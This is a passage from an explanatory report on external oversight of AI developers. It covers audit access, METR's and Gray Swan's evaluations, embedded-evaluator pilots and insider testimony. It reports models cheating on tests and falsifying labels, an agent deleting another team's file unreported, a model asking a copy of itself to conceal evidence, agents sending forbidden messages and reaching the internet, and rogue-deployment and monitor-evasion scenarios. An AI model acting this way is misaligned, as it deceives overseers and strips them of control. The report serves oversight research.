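A company's score also depends on how much it cooperates. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The Stanford team had to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, which had the best grade for information sharing in the Safety Index. The Stanford assessment also scored models that newer ones have long since replaced, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3.

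Both indices measure disclosure more directly than conduct, so a company can improve its grade by writing more without changing what its staff do. A company that frankly describes its weak monitoring deserves a higher transparency score than one that has excellent monitoring but publishes nothing, but the higher score doesn't mean its models are safer. More disclosure is still useful, and grades may well encourage it. In the second edition of the Stanford index, the eight developers also scored in the first edition improved by an average of 19 points. Someone else then has to check whether the disclosures are true.

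### How much of a model outsiders can examine

Tests by outsiders provide evidence that the company did not produce itself, but how much they can establish depends on what the company lets the testers see.

| Access | What testers can do | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests to a released product and study its answers | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter |
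| Pre-release model | Test before the public gets access, sometimes with safeguards removed | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Hidden chain of thought | Read the model's written reasoning for signs of deception or awareness of being tested | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
| Model internals | Examine the weights and computations, and retrain a copy | How the company uses and supervises the model |

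*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. With black-box access, a tester can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs, but not how the system gets from one to the other. White-box access adds the weights, the internal computations and the ability to retrain the model. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

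They argue in part that a black-box tester has to look for failures largely by trial and error, because a model can receive an almost unlimited variety of requests. Finding no failures this way is weak evidence that none exist. A tester who can see the model's computations can search in a more directed way. A tester can also retrain a copy of the model to find out whether it lacks some dangerous knowledge or has only learned not to show it, which may look identical from outside.

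They also argue that black-box tests seldom reveal the cause of the failures they find. If a chatbot gives biased answers, the cause may be its training data, its instructions or a filter, and a tester who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which. That makes the problem harder to fix and makes it harder to predict where it will recur. Outside-the-box information, such as how the company trained the model, helps testers know where to look for the cause.

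The main objection to wider access is that it makes theft and leaks more likely. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can use a controlled connection or work on the company's premises, under a contract that penalises leaks. These precautions cost money and do not remove the risk entirely, but companies already accept a similar risk with their own researchers.

A tester with white-box access can still run every black-box test, so the central argument is hard to dispute. It is still unclear how much the extra access helps. Researchers can interpret only some of what happens inside a large model, so an internal examination that finds no problems does not prove much either. Asking a model about its behavior is no substitute for testing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when questioned, and that they described it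 as wrong less than half the time.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of intermediate access. OpenAI gave METR a remote connection to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacks the usual guardrails. METR could read the raw chain of thought. It also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire from its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*. The access listed did not include the model's weights.

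METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. The method involves running the model on many software tasks and fitting a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is ½.

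METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result without properly solving the task. The overall result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score the attempts that involved cheating.

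| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the three figures differ so much. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at long tasks, and honestly succeeds in three, honestly fails in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards those five attempts. None of these is clearly right, because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks where it most needed them, which is why the middle interval extends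 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It instead assessed the model's abilities using other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the company's own figures, so it is less independent than a successful test would have been.

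White-box access would probably not have fixed the measurement. METR needed longer tasks with scoring that a model could not exploit, and evaluators can build those without seeing the weights. Casper and colleagues are right that black-box access is insufficient, but some obstacles come more from the state of the science than from limited access.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly obvious, and that OpenAI had found related incidents through its internal monitoring and shared them. If the company could catch these, METR reasoned, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model to change its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

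By the same logic, a better-behaved successor could be more worrying. If later models showed far fewer of these faults, METR would have to ask whether they had improved or had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR saw the model reason at length about the test it was in. The argument is sound but uncomfortable, because both good and bad behaviour in a test can now be grounds for concern. Only evidence about how the company trained and monitored the model could answer that question.

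Readers also have to consider that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The two had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. OpenAI let METR report that the model cheated more than any other, which suggests that the review was not heavy-handed. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If a company used such a right to stop a whole report, outsiders might never learn that the evaluation had happened.

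### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, has less access but more freedom. It launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result, so developers can't withhold bad results.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free some space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

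| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. Small differences near the top mean much less, because the uncertainty is large. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. That difference would matter to a business choosing an agent.

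The results also depend on what a tester counts as cheating and how the tester words the tasks, as METR noted about its own evaluation. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the AI Security Institute's computer-security tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs. That put it between its two predecessors, GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol had an exceptional cheating rate in METR's tests but looked ordinary in the Institute's, so a quoted cheating rate is incomplete without the name of the test.

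No single ranking covers every kind of safety either. In tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan also measures how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that a single attempt gets through is 1.4% for chemical weapons. This sounds reassuring, but if every attempt had the same independent chance, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time:

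1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, and a company may suspend the account long before the fiftieth attempt. Still, Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan has its own conflicts of interest. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test. However, Gray Swan is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia and still reported that prompt-injection attacks compromised one of Nvidia's models 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. It releases its data for free but sensibly keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which means other researchers cannot repeat the tests exactly.

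OpenAI's models went from the most cheating METR had detected in June to the least in Gray Swan's tests in December. Because the tests differ, nobody can say how much of the change is real. OpenAI may well have seen the problem and fixed it. But METR said it would find this pattern hard to interpret, and a tracker that relies on released models cannot show whether the newer ones cheat less or are harder to catch.

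### Unreleased models and company practice

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Criticism had shifted from how little AI companies used evaluators to the quality of the science and the evaluators' independence. In September, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. One principle, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is that evaluators should give the company time to fix what they find before they publish it. This is ordinary good practice for a security flaw, but a delay mostly helps the company when the finding is that it broke its own rules.

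Even an excellent test of a public model may not cover the company's newest model, because staff may already be working with a successor. If Anthropic keeps to its plan not to release "Model 1" and "Model 2", a public tracker will never include them. Results for a released model are a poor guide to internal models, which may be more capable, have fewer safeguards and have access to the company's own code.

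AI agents may work in large groups. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages that they were not supposed to be able to send. A test that runs one agent at a time would not reveal what a large group might do together.

Tests of models also don't assess the people who run them, who have to read the monitors' alerts, decide who gets access to a new model and delay a launch when the results are bad. A company could pass every test on Gray Swan's list and still ignore its own alerts. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Casper and others, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

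METR ran into this limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's confidence in OpenAI depended on the company not optimizing the chain of thought in training, monitoring internal use closely and sharing the incidents it found. METR could see the incidents that OpenAI chose to share, but with remote access to a finished model, it could not check how many there had been or what had happened during training. METR wrote that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether successive models were becoming safer or only better at evading the monitors.

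## Evaluators working inside the companies

In 2026, some frontier AI developers began giving outside evaluators part of that deeper access by letting them work inside the company. The arrangements so far are mostly short pilots, and each company still controls most of what the evaluators can see and publish.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Before the companies promised to let evaluators in, METR tried a related exercise, mostly from outside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents at work inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It proceeded in five steps:

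1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.
2. METR tested these models and some public ones. It added evidence from system cards, other publications and David Rein's three weeks at Anthropic.
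3. METR sorted the evidence under three headings: means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).
4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

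METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the situation to get worse within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR can do so without waiting for a model release because the exercise assesses companies rather than models.

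METR disclosed that, to get the companies' cooperation, it let any of them leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a company missing from the report, such as xAI, was not invited, declined, or left after reading its private report.

Silent exits can mislead readers. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave silently, readers see eight companies, one of them with serious problems, a rate of 12.5% instead of 30%. With a published list of every company that joined, readers would at least know that two had left.

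The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also held back to stay on good terms with the companies. It objected to relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This last choice may have had the biggest downside, because a regulator cannot tell from a joint verdict on four companies which one has the weakest safeguards, and a careless company can go unnoticed among careful ones.

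METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and the terms were better than those of some earlier evaluations, which METR could publish only with company approval. But a reader who commented on METR's summary saw a structural problem, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems true of any voluntary arrangement.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

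In late September 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. The paper argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It also repeated the familiar objection that such tests miss internal use and the company's own procedures.

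Short visits are also a poor way to study a model that can recognise tests. Apollo Research examined a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra over three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples its writing showed awareness that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

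Even if Astra mentioned the test in half of the samples and never falsified anything in those, its falsification rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of the older model's rate. However, a model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and an evaluator with three days has little chance of finding out how often that happens. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company would help, since the model has less reason to take that work for a test, but outsiders cannot see them.

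### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding a team of outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. He promised the team "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. This was the first step in his plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, because companies that agree to slow down need a way to verify that the others are slowing down too.

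OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day and also used the phrase "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled more general support, according to GovAI.

"Employee-like" can mean very different things, since an engineer who maintains a billing system may know nothing about how the company trains its models. GovAI suggests a stricter meaning, in which evaluators can see as much as senior alignment researchers or the employees who do similar risk assessments. Neither chief executive's phrase makes clear who decides what is relevant, or what happens if the company refuses a request.

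### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Organisation | What it is to examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints; conditions on publishing what staff say |
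| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One training run in the first phase; only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models; no public results about internal-only ones |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

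*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the access as covering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. This is much more than outside evaluators usually get, but "some of the same" is weaker than "employee-like".

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, was the bluntest about how its access differs from an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the two are "not comparable". Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to several models, their raw chains of thought, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve each team member, and can screen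 them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The second restriction withholds the results outsiders most need, because they can already test released models to some extent. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read the withheld results.

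In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and a place to work. Both intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

METR's agreement is narrow in a different way, because it covers a single training run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, examine what the model did in training and tests, and read the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. For an evaluator with few staff, thorough access to one important run may be more useful than superficial access to everything, but METR's findings will apply only to that run.

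Goodfire, an interpretability company, least resembles an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help OpenAI make its models safer, and it plans to publish some findings. But a consultant who helps debug a training run has a stake in the result, and is therefore a poor judge of whether the run was safe.

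Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Altman said that outside opinions on the company's safety work would become increasingly important. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord on AI, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible. Mowshowitz also credited OpenAI with choosing credible partners without being forced to, but worried that the company was retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

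### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement shows most clearly what an embedded evaluator can and cannot do at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within the company for four months. They will investigate "subversion", meaning any attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will check four claims:

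1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Subversion does not appear even under strong tests and red-teaming.
3. No model has tried it while working inside the company.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because if OpenAI's monitors cannot recognise subversive reasoning, the absence of recorded attempts is weak evidence that none occurred. The second claim is also weak by itself, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. The first matters longest, because a bad incentive in training could reappear in later models even if nobody has yet seen it cause harm.

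Apollo Research published an earlier version of the list on 1 October, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The second claim in that version was that strong tests suggest a model has no propensity for subversion. In the November version, the claim is only that strong tests do not elicit this propensity. The new wording is easier to check, but a company could truthfully make the claim about a model that behaves well only in tests.

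The work has two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and records of changes to the training. It also promised access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, to researchers who could provide context, and to the tools and computing power for independent tests.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on incentives in training and one on the other three claims. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls this right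 to describe its working conditions "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential.

The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitor stopped working for a week during training, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish what the engineer said.

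This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement gives the public something to hold against the company if it proves false. But the rule lets the company suppress true testimony about things the records don't show, which is the kind of information evaluators go inside to find. The engineer may worry that the request for an attestation will reveal who talked, especially after OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, as Forlini (2026) reported in October in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Apollo's right to report a refusal limits the damage, because readers will at least know that something is missing.

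Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, which could make it either better informed or more forgiving. Its earlier record gives some reassurance, because it includes a finding that is unflattering to OpenAI. In joint research, the two found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to prefer over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

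### The dispute over scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

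EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, judged that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient to assess the four claims.

The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Chen's reply concerns the initial access, which OpenAI could still widen, while Meinke was describing the whole assessment. But if Meinke is right, the access would not be enough to confirm any of the four claims. Seeing one part of one model's training could not confirm even the first claim for the rest of that training, and the third claim is about internal use, which comes after training.

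Narrow access affects the two possible answers differently. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, however little of the record Apollo had seen. Confirming the claim takes much broader coverage. As an illustration, suppose that models made k attempts at subversion, scattered at random through OpenAI's records, and that Apollo could read a share s of those records and would recognise any attempt it read. The chance that Apollo misses all of them is

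chance of finding nothing = (1 − s)ᵏ

If the records contained three attempts and Apollo read a random tenth of the records, it would miss all three about 73% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need to read about 63% of the records. In practice, OpenAI chooses the sample, so the attempts might all be in records Apollo never sees, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to hide them.

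A clean result from a narrow pilot should reassure people very little, though a bad result would still be informative. A company that expects good results should therefore want to give the evaluator broad access, since good results won't be convincing without it. OpenAI has a further reason to want this. Faisal reports that the company opposes publicly led oversight because, it says, the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that it offers outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. How well those organisations can do the job depends on the access they get.

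The episode also shows that Apollo's right to talk about its conditions has some value. Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, the public might have learned about the disagreement months later, or never. As of 5 December, the talks were ongoing.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic made the more definite promise because it committed to ongoing access, whereas Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI have end dates. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's six employees had moved into Anthropic's offices the month before.

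It is too early to judge the results. METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most influential work to come out of its access to the company, but it took 11 weeks, so METR must have started it by late August, before Amodei made his pledge. A company can evidently give outsiders a lot of useful evidence without embedding them. Permanent evaluators should add the ability to notice when something changes, but a few weeks are not enough to show whether they will.

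Amodei now wants governments to require embedded evaluators by law, and he lists this requirement among five principles for AI legislation. Such a law would suit Anthropic by also binding its competitors, but it would make Anthropic's own promise harder to withdraw.

### Seven questions of design

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the most detailed guide to these arrangements in September, before OpenAI signed its agreements. The guide lists seven questions that a company and an evaluator need to settle in advance.

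| Question | Main options | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any of the company's systems and practices | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or permanently | Permanently, or through repeated flexible visits until that is feasible |
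| When do they investigate? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
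| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

GovAI prefers permanent evaluators because the companies change quickly. Developers constantly retrain models, connect them to new tools and adjust their permissions, so a safeguard that works in December may fail by February. A company that knows when a visit will end can also put off its riskiest work until then. But permanent evaluation is expensive, and few organisations have qualified people. GovAI concedes that evaluators may have to move staff off pre-release model testing.

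The default rule on access may matter as much as the amount of access. GovAI wants evaluators to get whatever they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. At OpenAI, Transluce gets what the agreement lists and must ask for anything else, so OpenAI can keep evaluators out of an awkward area by doing nothing.

Besides access, an evaluator needs a specific claim that could turn out to be false, observations that could show it to be false, and permission to publish enough of those observations for readers to follow the reasoning. Without these, it could spend a year in the office, attend every meeting, and conclude only that the staff seemed conscientious. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should generally work by trying to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo's list of claims is an attempt to give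 evaluators specific claims to test.

Apollo also warned there that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access, too few resources, or too little influence on the company's decisions. People often overlook the last of these. GovAI proposes that the company publish a follow-up report stating which recommendations it will adopt and how, report regularly on its progress, and make a named senior employee responsible for the response. Transluce lists no such duty among its terms with OpenAI. Its findings will go to a committee of the board, which will decide how to respond.

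### Independence and goodwill

A week after the September pledges, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on how to make embedded evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five requirements:

- Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own them, govern them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
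- Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak directly to the board. Companies should have only a limited time to redact a report, and should do so only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not be able to punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit or by cutting off the evaluator's funding.
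- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

Some of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce and METR, so they stand to gain work if companies adopt these rules. The conditions are still sensible, and most resemble rules people would expect of any auditor.

OpenAI's agreements meet some of these conditions. The company chose four organisations with different skills, and Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and can go directly to the board's safety committee. But each organisation has its own subject, so they may rarely check the same thing, which would give readers few chances to see them disagree. Transluce's agreement allows redactions of any "non-public information", a far broader category than critical interests. Transluce says it does not have the access an employee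 has, and it does not mention any protection against retaliation.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the new arrangements lack some features of bank supervision. GovAI reports that banks inspected by the European Central Bank must give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems, and that certain senior examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. AI companies could copy all of these measures fairly easily, and OpenAI's programme already includes a secure workspace and cooling-off periods.

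The legal authority of bank inspectors is harder to copy. A bank cannot end an inspection because it dislikes the inspectors' questions, and the inspectors will return however the last visit went. METR and Apollo work at AI companies by invitation, so an evaluator that publishes something harsh may lose its access and the chance to find worse problems later.

A simple calculation shows how this can affect even an honest evaluator. Let V be the value to the public of the evaluator's future access, and p the chance that publishing a particular criticism would end that access. An evaluator that cares only about the public should publish the criticism if

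value of publishing it now > p × V

If future access is worth 100 on some scale and a criticism has a 10% chance of ending it, the evaluator will hold back findings worth less than 10 and still publish the serious ones. This roughly matches METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR dropped minor unflattering claims but stood by its main conclusions. A legal right of access would bring that chance close to zero, so the evaluator would have no reason to hold anything back.

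The calculation gives some reason to trust voluntary evaluators about very serious dangers. It also suggests that their reports will make the companies look somewhat better than they are, because small unreported problems may add up. Evaluators with better access also have more to lose if they are expelled.

### The companies' reasons for limits

Developers have some good reasons to be careful. Evaluators inside an office may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and they could later take what they learn to a competitor. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has to trust it with secrets the other would like to have. GovAI suggests the usual precautions, such as company-managed devices, logs of what evaluators open, checks on what they take away and a waiting period before they can join a rival. It adds that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators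 could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to leave for a competitor directly.

Working inside may also be more secure than working remotely. A remote evaluator who needs to examine a model's internal workings has to connect over the internet, and someone who stole the evaluator's credentials might be able to steal the model's weights. An evaluator on the company's premises can do the same work on machines the company controls. Security is therefore a weak reason to keep evaluators out, though it is a reason to supervise them closely.

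Companies also worry about what evaluators will find. A company that has publicly praised its monitoring may not want anyone to discover that the monitoring missed something. An evaluation also creates a legal risk, because a court can demand the evaluator's records. GovAI cites a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as evaluations are voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing to be evaluated.

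GovAI answers that developers will largely have to accept such risks, since the purpose of an assessment is to find out whether something is wrong. It also suggests that companies could check a draft for factual errors, publish a reply to findings they dispute, and even have an exit clause that lets them withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. The first two seem harmless, but an exit clause would bring back the main weakness of METR's pilot, because the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to use it. If companies insist on one, evaluators should at least be free to announce that a company has withdrawn.

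The weakest objection is that evaluators take up staff time. Someone has to vet them, set up their equipment and answer their questions, but a company does much the same for every new employee. Incidents disrupt work too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

One risk on GovAI's list is that employees may tell an evaluator things in casual conversation that they would never put in a formal document, including concerns they have not raised with their managers. A company's lawyers would consider this a leak of confidential information, but to outsiders it may be the most valuable thing an embedded evaluator can learn, provided the evaluator can find a way to confirm it.

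## What employees and journalists reveal

Employees know things that companies rarely write down and that model tests cannot measure, such as how hard managers push for a launch, what happened after someone raised a warning, and whether people follow the rules. An employee who tells an evaluator about these things informally could also tell a journalist, a legislator or the public.

On 5 October 2026, three former employees of AI companies testified to the New York City Council. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies move fast and fix things later, like startups. He added that AI now writes most of their code and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). A company's approval records would not show how carefully staff had checked the code.

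Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, a 25-page document that proposed contract terms and ways to oversee the work. By his account, which Stan reports, Google signed the deal before its senior policy staff had finished reviewing the document. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet during a test. But he had left the company two years before the incident, so he did not witness it. Former insiders often mix what they saw with what they have since read or heard, and their audiences may not notice.

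### Non-disparagement and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI used contracts to discourage such criticism. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. The company said it had never taken anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released former employees from the promise.

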